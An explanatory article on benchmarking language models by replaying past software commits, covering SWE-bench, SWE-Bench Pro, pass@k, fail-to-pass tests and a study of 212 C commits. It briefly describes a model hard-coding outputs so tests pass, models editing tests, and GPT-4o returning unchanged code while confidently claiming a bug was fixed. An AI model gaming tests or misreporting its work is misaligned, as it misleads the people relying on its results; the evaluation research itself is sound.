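# Evaluating large language models on real commit histories

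## Commits, test suites and coding benchmarks

Commit replay evaluates a large language model by returning a software project to its state before a past change, asking the model to make that change, and running the project's tests on the result. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text and source code to write both on request. Companies now give such models a good deal of their routine programming and need to know which model does it well, and many rely on published scores. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners choose models by their results on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of tasks built from the histories of 11 open-source projects.

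The older way to measure programming skill is a synthetic benchmark, a set of exercises that researchers write for testing, each usually a short, self-contained function. Commit replay is attractive because it uses changes that somebody once needed. How much of an advantage this is depends on how software projects record and check their changes.

### How a project records its changes

A small Python program might convert durations into seconds, so that when a user types "1h30m", a function named `parse_duration` returns 5400. The program's files are kept in a repository, a folder together with the complete history of its contents. A version control system keeps that history, and most teams use Git.

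A developer saves finished work to a repository as a commit, which records a change to the project's files along with a message describing it, the developer's name, the date and a pointer to the previous commit, called its parent. GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) explains that Git stores each commit as a snapshot of the whole project. Git computes a diff, the list of lines added and removed, on demand by comparing a commit with its parent. A patch is a diff in a text file that someone can apply to another copy of the code. Snapshots are convenient for evaluation because the parent commit holds the state of the project before a given change, and one command restores it.

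Now suppose a user finds that "2h" returns 0, because the code fails when no minutes follow the hours. He opens an issue, a written report on the project's website that describes a bug or requests a feature. The developer edits two lines and commits them with the message "Accept durations without minutes". In most projects, she then opens a pull request instead of changing the shared copy of the code directly. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge code changes from one line of development into another. Her colleagues read the diff, comment on particular lines, wait for the automated checks and then merge the change.

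Commit messages vary widely in how much they explain. One from Git's own history, reproduced by GitHub, describes two bugs and ends by noting that a test now succeeds. The code used the wrong email address, and it measured a length from the wrong variable, so the length was always zero. A programmer could nearly rewrite the fix from that message alone. Another commit in the same history has only the message "Git 2.29.2". The difference matters when a message or an issue serves as the task statement, the text that tells a model what to change.

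### Unit tests, regression tests and continuous integration

Along with her two edited lines, the developer adds a unit test, a few lines of code that run one component of the program and check what comes back:

```
def test_hours_only():
    assert parse_duration("2h") == 7200
```

This test fails on the old code and passes on the new code. The project already had a test that "1h30m" gives 5400, which has to pass both before and after the change. That one is a regression test, meaning it guards against changes that break something that used to work. After the merge, the new test also serves as a regression test for every later change.

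Tests are most useful when they run often. Martin Fowler's *Continuous Integration* (2024) describes the practice of that name, in which every member of a team merges changes into the shared code at least daily, and a server builds the program and runs the tests on each new commit. If a colleague had reorganised `parse_duration` that morning, the server would show within minutes whether the two changes still worked together. Fowler considers a programmer's work on a feature finished only when the feature works and automated tests demonstrate it.

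Commit replay depends on this habit. For many past changes, a well-kept repository contains the code before the change, some description of what people wanted, the developers' own change (the reference patch) and at least one test that distinguishes the old behaviour from the new. Nobody had to produce any of this specifically to evaluate a model.

The same habit also creates a weakness. By Fowler's standard, a test suite is good if nobody could comment out a line or reverse a condition without some test failing, though he concedes that tests never find everything. The suite for `parse_duration` falls well short of this standard. A programmer or a model could add a line that returns 7200 whenever the input is exactly "2h", and both tests would pass even though "3h" would still return 0.

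### HumanEval and synthetic benchmarks

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, the best-known synthetic benchmark, together with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python. Each of HumanEval's 164 problems gives the model the first line of a function, with its name and arguments, and a docstring, a plain-language description inside the code. The model writes the rest of the function, which is then run against tests the model has not seen, an average of 7.7 per problem.

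Some of the problems are very easy. One docstring specifies a function that returns a list with every element increased by 1, which takes a single line of code. Codex got it right in about 90% of attempts. Another problem includes a function that scrambles a string by rotating its letters in groups of three, and the task is to write the function that unscrambles the string. Codex succeeded at this about once in 200 attempts.

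Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, Chen and colleagues reported a pass rate named pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. They generated n = 200 answers per problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated for each problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

before averaging over the problems. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn at random from the 200 are all wrong. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. If 20 of 200 answers pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%, so a score means little until one knows how many attempts it allowed. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt, and a version with further training on standalone functions reached 77.5% when any one of 100 attempts could count.

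Running tests improved on earlier practice. Researchers had mostly scored generated code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, although two programs that share almost no lines can behave identically. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often got higher resemblance scores than correct ones. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex had learned from public code on GitHub, where solutions to existing exercises were easy to find. More than ten public repositories held answers to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The benchmark was the same for every model and needed little compute and no human marker, and others soon copied its format.

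HumanEval no longer distinguishes strong models from one another. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, puts frontier models at or above 95% on both HumanEval and MBPP, a similar collection of 974 short tasks from Google. Most of the remaining errors come from faults in the exercises themselves. The review treats these scores as real evidence of ability and concludes that writing well-specified, self-contained code is no longer the bottleneck. HumanEval does not test whether a model can find the two lines to edit in a project of several hundred thousand.

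### From bug databases to SWE-bench

Researchers were taking test material from project histories well before language models could program. People who study software testing need faulty programs to try their tools on, and for a long time they planted the faults themselves. The Siemens suite of 1994 consisted of seven C programs, none longer than 512 lines, with faults inserted by hand. Planted faults may not resemble the ones developers introduce by accident, so *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) collected 357 real bugs from the version histories of five Java programs. Each bug came with a faulty and a fixed version of the program, and at least one test that failed on the first and passed on the second. Developers often bundle a fix with unrelated edits, so Just and colleagues removed those edits from the diffs by hand.

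The collection was intended for testing research, but a neighbouring field, automatic program repair, adopted it almost at once. In automatic program repair, software searches for a patch that makes a failing test pass. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) said that such work needed real bugs in large applications, with test suites that encode the expected behaviour. In 2018 another Java collection, *Bugs.jar*, also required every entry to have a written bug report and at least one test that already passed, to guard against regressions. By then, everything needed for a commit replay existed except a program that could read the bug report and act on it.

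In 2021, Codex could write a single function some of the time, so short exercises were about the right size for testing it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) returned to project histories with a far larger task. It has 2,294 problems drawn from the issues and merged pull requests of 12 popular Python projects. The model gets the text of an issue and the whole codebase, on average 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, and has to produce a patch. The human developers' patches changed 33 lines on average, usually in one or two files. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the problems.

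Many similar benchmarks followed. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 672 code benchmarks in *Position* and counted 35 new project-level ones in 2024 and 97 in 2025. Scores have also risen steeply. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of 642 tasks on the revised SWE-Bench Pro (Dan and colleagues, October 2026), so the strongest models are close to the maximum score on this benchmark too.

### A single answer and an agent harness

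The gap between 1.96% and 99.4% reflects more than better models, even setting aside that the tasks differ. Claude 2 had to answer in one attempt, without opening files or running anything. A search program selected files whose wording resembled the issue and pasted them into the request. At the setting where Claude 2 did best, only 35% of these selections included at least one file the developers had edited. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied exactly the edited files, the score rose to 4.8%. Researchers still use single-answer tests for some purposes. In *FrontierCS* (2025), a collection of hard computer science problems, a model's first solution is final, and the model cannot run the code or see test results.

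Claude Opus 5 worked inside an agent harness, a program that lets a model read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. To fix the bug in `parse_duration`, a model in a harness can search the project for the function, call it with "2h", get 0 back, change the code, run the tests and try again if one fails. The harness also determines how much of the earlier work stays in the model's context, what happens after an error and when the attempt ends. Terms vary between papers. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) uses "agent scaffold" for this program and reserves "evaluation harness" for the separate software that sets up the tasks and checks the results.

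Changing the harness can make a large difference to a model's score. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people screened for clarity and fair tests. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on it as 52.8% with a minimal harness and 63.2% with one that offers more tools. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro of 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Six leading models in the standard harness were only 4.9 points apart. From this and similar cases, they argue that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks and among models of similar strength.

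That may overstate it, since one model's gap between two harnesses is weak evidence about harnesses in general. Dan and colleagues found that for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, switching harness changed the cost of a run more than its success rate. There is also no standard correction for the harness. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared pairs of harnesses across pairs of models on the same 500 tasks. In six of nine comparisons, the advantage of one harness over the other depended significantly on which model they ran, and the order of the harnesses reversed twice. A score therefore measures a model and a harness together, and it is not comparable with a single answer from a model without a harness. Michels and colleagues trace an often-quoted rise from 1.74% for GPT-4 without a harness in 2023 to 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That rise combines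 better models with better harnesses, and it also includes a switch from the full SWE-bench to the screened subset.

Even when the model and harness are known, a score has a narrow meaning. Shayanfar and colleagues point out that a task counts as resolved when the patch passes the benchmark's tests, which does not establish that the project's maintainers would have merged it. Replaying real commits may give a software team better evidence of how useful a model will be than short exercises do, but that evidence could mislead for several reasons. The past commits may differ from the team's future work. The solutions may have been in the model's training data. A wrong patch may pass the tests, or a correct one may fail them. A model that handles single changes well may also do badly over months of work in which each change builds on the last.

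## How a past commit is turned into a task for a model

*Collections-C* is an open-source library of data structures for the C language. One of them, the deque, is a list that lets a program add or remove items at either end. Its function `deque_remove_at` should remove and return the item at a given position, but it sometimes returned the wrong item. A developer fixed the bug by changing one variable name, and explained in the commit message that "the correct element is the one at index p". In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) replayed this commit with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the model failed.

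Without their type declarations, the two lines that matter are:

```
p = (deque->first + index) & c
removed = deque->buffer[index]
```

The deque keeps its items in an array that wraps round, so the first item can be in any slot. The first line calculates p, the slot that holds item number `index`, and `& c` returns the count to 0 after the last slot. In an array of 8 slots whose first item is in slot 6, item 2 is in slot 0. The faulty second line reads slot 2 instead, and the fix changes it to read `buffer[p]`. When the first item is in slot 0, p equals `index` and the bug has no effect.

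Turning a change like this into a task takes several steps. Most involve choices by the benchmark's builders that affect what a score means.

### Selecting commits and restoring the old code

Most commits make poor tasks. Many only edit documentation or raise a version number, and many come without a test. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues kept a pull request only if it had been merged, its text or commit messages linked it to an issue with a phrase such as "fixes #24", and it edited a file with a word like "test" in its path. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) searched for pairs of consecutive commits that together show a problem and its solution. Chong and colleagues looked for commits that changed one function in one file and had an informative message, but did not require a new test. The deque fix met their criteria, but it could enter SWE-bench only with a linked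 issue and an edited test file.

Restoring the parent commit is easy if it still exists. Maintainers can rewrite or delete parts of a project's history, so Jimenez and colleagues copied each repository, including its commits, on the day they collected the tasks.

Old code can be hard to run because a project from several years ago may need versions of Python and a dozen libraries that current machines don't usually have. Evaluators usually recreate this setup in a container, an isolated system that starts in the same state on any computer, most often using Docker. *Speculative Forking* (2026), a paper on automating this work, divides the setup into a base image with the operating system and language, a list of installation commands, and a script that runs the relevant tests.

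Jimenez and colleagues tried building one environment for each task, which was the most reliable option but took too much manual work. They also tried a single environment based on a project's latest version, but it often could not run the project's older code. They settled on one environment for each release version and wrote the installation steps by hand. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) automates the procedure and works out the installation steps only once per repository. This allowed it to collect more than 32,000 tasks in 20 programming languages, though it probably excludes older commits that the shared steps do not fit.

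If the environment is faulty, a test can fail because a library is missing, and in the results this looks the same as a failure caused by the model's mistake. Even widely used benchmarks have some tasks with this problem. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how the research group runs the benchmark of the same name, lists 16 of the 500 tasks as unreliable on the group's machines. Some of these tasks have tests that need a network connection, and some use old project versions that do not work with the libraries specified for them.

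### The task statement and the withheld tests

A commit that fixes a bug and adds a test contains both the solution and a way to check it. Jimenez and colleagues separate the two by file path. Edits to test files become the test patch, and all other edits become the reference patch. The model receives the code from the parent commit without either patch. If it could read the new tests, it could write code that satisfied only those tests.

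The task also needs a statement of what to change. SWE-bench uses the title and description of each linked issue, plus any comments posted before the pull request's first commit. It leaves out later comments because they might discuss the solution. The resulting statements average 195 words.

Chong and colleagues instead inserted the commit message into a fixed template that also names the function, and attached the file containing that function. For the deque bug, they therefore gave GPT-4o both the name of the function to edit and the correct index. They chose this example to see whether a model could make a one-line change that the request suggests.

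Few commit messages contain enough detail to serve as a task description. The message for one commit behind SWE-Bench Pro contains only an issue number and a note that the commit enables the import of contacts in vCard 4.0 format. The annotators rewrote it as a full bug report, with steps to reproduce the failure and a list of expected behaviours. The list includes requirements missing from the original message, such as that the importer should skip properties it does not recognise rather than abandon the file.

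Deng and colleagues added two more parts to the statement. A list of requirements describes behaviour that the tests check, such as the exact wording of an error message. Where a change introduces new functions or classes, an interface section gives their names, inputs and outputs. Without this section, a model could write a correct function and fail because the tests call it by another name.

### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

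Before any model sees a task, the evaluators run the tests twice. The first run uses the parent code with the new tests added, and the second uses the same code with the reference patch applied as well. If T is the set of tests they run, two subsets of it matter for grading:

$$F = \{t \in T : t \text{ fails before the reference patch and passes after it}\}$$

$$P = \{t \in T : t \text{ passes both before and after the reference patch}\}$$

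F is the set of fail-to-pass tests, which check whether the model made the requested change. P is the set of pass-to-pass tests, which check whether it broke anything. Jimenez and colleagues dropped every candidate task for which F was empty and ignored tests that failed even after the developers' own change (the reference patch) was applied.

The deque bug shows why sorting the tests takes two runs. A test that fills a new deque from slot 0 and then removes an item from the middle appears to cover `deque_remove_at`, but it passes on the faulty code and belongs in P. A test belongs in F only if the deque's first item is in some other slot, for instance after the program has removed an item from the front.

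In SWE-bench, T includes only the tests in files that the pull request edited. A model can therefore break a feature covered by another test file without affecting its score, although the project's own continuous integration would probably have caught the mistake. The median task has one test in F and 51 in P.

Jimenez and colleagues also removed tasks whose first run produced errors about missing names. These errors usually mean that a test calls a function that the reference patch created, and a model cannot infer its name. The filter removes impossible tasks, but it also favours repairs to existing functions over new features. SWE-Bench Pro can keep tasks that add new functions because its interface section gives their names.

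Some tests are flaky: they pass on some runs and fail on others with the same code. They may depend on the time of day, a network connection or the order in which other tests run. A flaky test that fails on the first run and passes on the second ends up in F, and a correct change can later fail it by chance. Deng and colleagues ran the tests several times on the reference solution and dropped any problem whose tests did not pass every time. People then read each fail-to-pass test and removed those that were irrelevant to the task statement or too broad. *SWE-rebench V2* attaches diagnostic labels for flaky tests and unclear statements, so users can decide what to exclude.

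Running each test a few times reliably catches only the flakiest ones. A test that fails at random on 5% of runs has about a 77% chance of passing five times in a row.

### Collecting and grading the model's change

A model that gives a single answer returns a patch or, as in the study by Chong and colleagues, a new version of the function, which their software inserts into the old file. An agent edits the files directly, and the evaluators take its changes when it stops. Epoch AI lets each model run commands and edit files in a loop until it finishes or uses up its budget of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. It then grades the code as the model left it. The container has no network access and no Git history from after the issue, because that history includes the human solution. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports altering the SWE-Bench Pro containers for the same reason.

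Epoch AI also tells models not to modify the tests, and its stated reason is fairness. A model might rename a function and update the existing tests to match, which can be good practice in ordinary work. The project's original tests would then call the function by its old name and fail.

To grade a patch, Jimenez and colleagues restore the parent commit, install the project, add the withheld tests, apply the model's patch and run the test script. If the patch does not apply because its line numbers are wrong, they try once to repair it with a program. A patch that still does not apply scores zero. The task is resolved only if every test in F and every test in P passes, and any test missing from the output counts as a failure.

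GPT-4o's answer to the deque problem would fail under this rule before any test started, because the code did not compile. The code read the item from slot p, as the commit message suggested. But GPT-4o also rewrote the line that calculates p, taking the starting position from a field called `deque->head`, which does not exist, even though Chong and colleagues had attached the file that declares the deque and its real fields. It also deleted three variables unrelated to the bug.

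A change that nearly works also scores zero. Suppose F has 2 tests and P has 340, and a model's change passes both tests in F but breaks one in P. It passes 341 of 342 tests, or 99.7%, but the task is still unresolved, and the model gets the same score as if it had done nothing. Jimenez and colleagues call this outcome "Breaking Resolved" and count it separately in their error analysis.

Strict scoring is reasonable because most teams would not merge a change that breaks a working feature, but the score doesn't show how close a model came. *SWE-Nexus* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports partial scores alongside the share of tasks a system completes.

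### Resolved rate and pass@k

The resolved rate R is the share of tasks that a model resolves. If $r_i$ is 1 when it resolves task i and 0 otherwise, then for N tasks

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

With one attempt per task, this rate is the same as pass@1, and Deng and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. It is an estimate from a limited number of tasks. In 2025, Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, listed GPT-5 at 23.3% on 731 tasks, plus or minus 3.1 percentage points, which is the usual 95% margin for a proportion, $1.96\sqrt{R(1-R)/N}$. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7%, which is too close to rank either model above the other. The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but tasks from the same repository share code and conventions, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

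The number of tasks can differ even between reports on the same benchmark. Epoch AI scores models on 484 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and notes that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out the other 16 tasks could shift its scores by at most 3.2 points. The real effect is probably far smaller, because models had already solved 11 of those tasks in other runs.

When a model makes several attempts at each task, evaluators can report pass@k, calculated with the formula that Chen and colleagues used for HumanEval. Suppose a model resolves a task in 2 of 5 attempts. Its pass@1 on that task is 40%. Three of the 10 possible pairs of attempts contain no success, so its pass@2 is 70%.

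Chen and colleagues show that treating 40% as a fixed chance of success and calculating $1 - 0.6^2$, which gives 64%, produces an estimate that is too low on average. This is because the calculation allows for drawing the same failed attempt twice.

They also point out that pass@k describes the best of k attempts as chosen by someone who already knows the tests. Evaluators replaying a commit know them, but a developer who wants a bug fixed today often has no test for the fix yet and would have to read all k patches to find the good one. For most teams, pass@1 is therefore more useful.

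### Building SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

Jimenez and colleagues looked for candidate projects among the 100 most downloaded Python packages of August 2023, reasoning that popular projects tend to have better documentation and tests. They collected 93,139 pull requests from the 12 repositories they used. Only 11,407 were merged pull requests that resolved an issue and edited a test file. About half of these did not install or run properly, and the checks on the test results removed more than half of the rest. That left 2,294 tasks, or 2.5% of the pull requests collected.

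The tasks that passed the filters are unevenly spread across projects. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 of them, and together with the algebra package SymPy it accounts for more than half of the benchmark. Flask, a smaller web framework, supplies 11. The pass rate also varied by project. Of the candidates from Requests, a library for sending web requests, 44 of 84 became tasks, compared with 57 of 787 from the code checker Pylint. A SWE-bench score therefore largely reflects performance on changes to Django and SymPy that happened to be easy to test.

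People checked little of this material individually until the following year. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or higher. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issue statements and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total. It acknowledges that this was probably overcautious.

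OpenAI kept as many as possible of the remaining tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, and chose the rest at random to reach 500. Only 45 of the 500 would take that long. GPT-4o's best score on these 500 tasks was 33.2%, compared with 16% on the full SWE-bench. Easier tasks might explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that many of the removed tasks were close to impossible. The review missed some problems, and after a later audit OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the 500-task set.

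Deng and colleagues objected that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need changes to only one or two lines. When they built SWE-Bench Pro, they excluded changes of ten lines or fewer. Its reference patches average 107 lines across about four files. The projects include business applications, consumer applications and developer tools, and are written mainly in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. Professional engineers built the containers by hand.

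The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, divided into three sets:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories, and anyone can download it. Most published scores refer to this set.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories. Scale AI keeps it private, so that it can later check whether models do better on the public tasks than on similar ones that developers could not have tuned them for.
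- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that Scale AI obtained from startups. The company publishes scores on these but not the code.

All the open-source projects have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training on the code.

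Deng and colleagues also describe each repository as contributing 50 to 100 tasks, to stop any single project from dominating. The public and held-out sets fit that description, averaging 66 and 72 tasks per repository. The commercial set averages only 15, so its results are weak evidence about any one company's code. They do not report how many commit pairs they started with, so readers cannot calculate a survival rate to compare with SWE-bench's 2.5%.

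### What the design choices change

The source of the task statement strongly affects what a replay measures. Someone who writes a commit message already knows the solution and may give it away, as in the deque fix, or may see no need to explain it, as with the vCard import. An issue usually comes from someone who has seen the symptom but does not know the cause. That makes it closer to the request a programmer would really receive, but it may leave out details that the tests check. A statement written with the tests in view includes those details, but it also gives away some of what a programmer would have had to work out.

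Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks under a fixed cost limit when given the full statement, but only 8.4% when given the rewritten issue without the requirements and interface. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to false rejects, since a model without the extra details can write a valid solution that the tests do not accept.

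This is surely part of the explanation, but the requirements also specify what to build, which makes the task easier. The experiment does not separate the two effects. Its result is also hard to reconcile with the stated aim that the rewritten issue should be sufficient on its own. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that, with the additions, the benchmark tests whether a model can implement a detailed specification, not whether it can resolve an ambiguous one.

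Yu and colleagues go further and create tasks without a historical commit. They argue that a past change gives a task convenient boundaries but does not show which functions the tests exercise. Their software traces the functions that selected tests run, removes the bodies of those functions, and generates a specification of the missing behaviour for a model to implement. Following the fail-to-pass idea, it keeps a task only if the tests pass on the original code and at least one fails after the removal. These tasks are easier to control, but they do not correspond to changes that anyone requested.

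Whether a model gets one answer or many steps also affects what is measured. A compiler would immediately report GPT-4o's invented field, and an agent could have read the error and tried again. Chong and colleagues deliberately ruled this out because they thought a model should save developers time without repeated prompting, which earlier findings showed can introduce new bugs. Their argument is weaker for an agent that runs the compiler itself, because the developer does nothing between attempts. A single-answer replay measures the quality of a first draft, which matters less now that developers do so much of the work through agents.

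Evaluators who use agents have to decide whether to give every model the same harness. *SWE-rebench* (2025) gives every model the same instructions and the same deliberately simple loop, so that differences in score reflect the models. The drawback is that no model gets the tools it works best with. The SWE-bench website has two rankings, one open to any combination of model and software and another that compares models that are given only a command line.

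The last choice is how to decide whether a change is correct. Project tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Chong and colleagues also used the Clang static analyser, a program that examines C code without running it and flags dangerous patterns, such as using a pointer that may not point to anything. It can find faults in code that no test reaches, but it can't check whether the code does what the commit was meant to do. A function can be free of warnings and still return the wrong item. Because some commits came without a relevant test, two doctoral students also inspected every generated change by hand, which is practical for a few hundred changes but not for tens of thousands.

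A language model can read attempts more cheaply than a person can. Deng and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort failed attempts by cause, based on the last 20 steps of each, and cited earlier work in which such judgements agreed with human ones 87% of the time. That rate of agreement is high enough for describing common types of failure. But if a judge with a similar error rate decided which patches were correct, its errors could easily change scores by more than the gaps between the leading models, so SWE-Bench Pro uses tests for that instead.

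## A study of 212 commits from eight C projects

The deque fix that GPT-4o got wrong is one of 212 past changes that Chong and colleagues replayed in their April 2026 study. They ran the projects' own tests on the models' code, and two doctoral students then read every change. GPT-4o's code passed 124 of the 143 test suites that the researchers could run on it (87%), but the students judged only 69 of its 212 changes correct (33%).

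### The commits and the models

The sample has 187 bug fixes and 25 small features. The median bug fix changed 4 lines and the median feature 15. Chong and colleagues included only single-function changes because they expected models to struggle with anything more complex. They also required each commit message to explain what changed and why. In earlier research they cite, about 56% of open-source commits met that standard. The sample therefore leans towards small, well-described changes.

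It does not follow these rules perfectly. One fix in *Collections-C* covers three functions, and the tasks from two projects come from changelog entries, which summarise what changed in a release.

The eight projects vary widely in size. Collections-C and libhl are libraries of data structures with a few thousand lines each, and jansson, which handles the JSON data format, is about as small. Packcc and Bison generate parsers, which are programs that work out the structure of a text, and Vsftpd is a file-transfer server. The two largest projects, with more than a million lines each, are FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, and wolfSSL, which encrypts network connections.

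GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's servers. The other two models, Ministral3 with 14 billion parameters and Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion, ran on a laptop. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and models with more of them are usually more capable but need more memory. Each model received the commit message, the function's name and the whole file, and answered once. The laptop ran out of memory on 14 of the 22 wolfSSL tasks with Qwen3-Coder, so the model's score of zero on that project is partly due to the hardware.

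Before running any tests, the researchers checked the code with the Clang static analyser. It reported 159 problems in GPT-4o's code and 61 in the developers' own. But 71 of the 159 were invented names or basic C errors that a compiler would have caught. Most of the remaining difference came from unsafe casts, which are conversions between data types that can lose information or corrupt memory. GPT-4o's code had 64 of these and the developers' code had 34. Qwen3-Coder's code had 53 problems, fewer than the developers' code, but 44 of its answers were empty or incomplete and gave the analyser little to examine.

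### Test results and inspection

The table gives the results by project. Its percentages are calculated from the study's counts and sometimes differ from the rates the study reports. For wolfSSL, the study reports 15%, but 3 correct changes out of 22 is 13.6%.

| Project | Commits | Median file (lines) | Suites GPT-4o passed | GPT-4o correct | Ministral3 correct | Qwen3-Coder correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
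| jansson | 20 | 667 | 15 of 19 | 12 (60%) | 6 (30%) | 8 (40%) |
| *Collections-C* | 20 | 493 | 16 of 18 | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | 10 (50%) |
| libhl | 20 | 557 | 13 of 19 | 11 (55%) | 6 (30%) | 7 (35%) |
| Bison | 24 | 430 | 5 of 11 | 10 (42%) | 4 (17%) | 7 (29%) |
| packcc | 5 | 4,465 | 2 of 3 | 2 (40%) | 0 | 2 (40%) |
| Vsftpd | 26 | 656 | no suite | 9 (35%) | 4 (15%) | 5 (19%) |
| wolfSSL | 22 | 23,923 | 17 of 17 | 3 (14%) | 0 | 0 |
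| FFmpeg | 75 | 1,066 | 56 of 56 | 10 (13%) | 4 (5%) | 9 (12%) |
| All | 212 | | 124 of 143 | 69 (33%) | 34 (16%) | 48 (23%) |

Part of the gap between 87% and 33% comes from the denominators. The test result leaves out code that did not compile and commits without a usable suite, while the inspection covers everything. To find out how often the tests accepted wrong code, one needs to know which of the passing changes were wrong. Chong and colleagues do not report this, but their project totals set a minimum. If $a_p$ is the number of GPT-4o's changes that passed in project p, and $c_p$ is the number that the readers judged correct, then the number of wrong changes that passed is at least

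$$\sum_p \max(0,\; a_p - c_p)$$

In FFmpeg, 56 changes passed and only 10 were correct, so at least 46 of the passes were false accepts, wrong changes that the tests let through. WolfSSL adds 14, *Collections-C* 4, jansson 3 and libhl 2. The total is 69 of the 124 passing changes, or 56%. (It is a coincidence that the readers also judged 69 changes correct.)

This minimum depends on the readers being right. The two readers independently compared each change with the developers' version and traced by hand what the code would do with an input that triggered the bug. They agreed on every change. Perfect agreement over some 600 changes is unusual, and seeing the developers' solution may have led both readers to the same mistakes. However, they did not require a match with that solution, since 49 of the 69 GPT-4o changes they accepted differed from it. If all 124 changes that passed the tests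 were correct, the readers must have rejected at least 69 correct changes.

Bison shows the opposite pattern. The readers judged ten changes correct, but only five passed. Four of its tasks had no test suite, so at least one accepted change must have failed its tests or not compiled. Either the readers missed a fault or the test run rejected a valid change.

The compilation figures are harder to reconcile. For FFmpeg, the test results list no compile errors from GPT-4o, but the inspection lists 18 changes that would not compile. Both can be true only if all 18 are among the 19 FFmpeg commits without a test result. The researchers may have counted a test suite as unavailable whenever GPT-4o's code did not compile, but they do not explain how they counted. If they did, the score of 56 out of 56 covers only changes that had already compiled.

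### Why the tests accepted wrong changes

Many of the commits fix a bug without adding a test for it. The project's existing tests had missed the bug, so they usually pass whether or not the model fixes it. A model can then pass by returning the file unchanged, which GPT-4o did 15 times, including 8 times in FFmpeg.

One of these empty answers was for the three-function fix in *Collections-C*. The fix concerns a hash table, which looks up values by their keys. The code could crash if the table already held an entry with an empty key and the program then used another key that belonged in the same slot. The developers added a check for the empty key. GPT-4o returned all three functions unchanged, with a confident statement that the bug was gone. A test would expose the bug only if it put those two keys in the table together.

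Bugs in C can also escape tests because they don't affect the program's output. In libhl, a function failed to release memory in two places. GPT-4o fixed one of these leaks, but a program with the other would still return the right values. In jansson, a function released the memory that held a key and then used the key in an error message. The developers reversed the two steps, with the commit message "Fix a use after free". None of the three models found this fix. Released memory often keeps its old contents for a while, so a test of the faulty code can pass by luck.

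The tests did catch some damage to existing features. When asked to make packcc accept escaped backslashes, GPT-4o deleted the code for three other special characters, and the suite failed. FFmpeg's regression suite, FATE, needs a separate download of sample audio and video files. Chong and colleagues do not mention whether they installed these files.

Even with the samples, much of FFmpeg is untested. An undated coverage report from FFmpeg shows that its tests run 58.7% of the lines and 50.3% of the branches, the alternative paths code can take at a decision. They run none of the 2,726 lines in the main file of its media player, ffplay. The tests cannot detect a wrong fix in code they don't run, and they may not check what a line does even when they run it.

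Benchmarks in the SWE-bench tradition avoid the worst of this problem. *SWE-rebench V2* describes fail-to-pass testing as their primary way of judging a change, and an unchanged file always fails such a test. Chong and colleagues checked that the developers' code passed each suite, but report no check that the old code failed. The 56% figure therefore doesn't show how many wrong patches SWE-bench accepts. It is more relevant to a team that replays its own commits with whatever tests it has. Such a team could require a fail-to-pass test for each task, which would exclude many commits, or it could have people read the results.

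### Success by project, size and type of change

GPT-4o's success rate varied widely by project. It got 13 of 97 changes right (13%) in FFmpeg and wolfSSL, and 56 of 115 (49%) in the other six projects. The overall rate of 33% mostly reflects how many commits the researchers took from each group, with FFmpeg alone making up more than a third of the sample.

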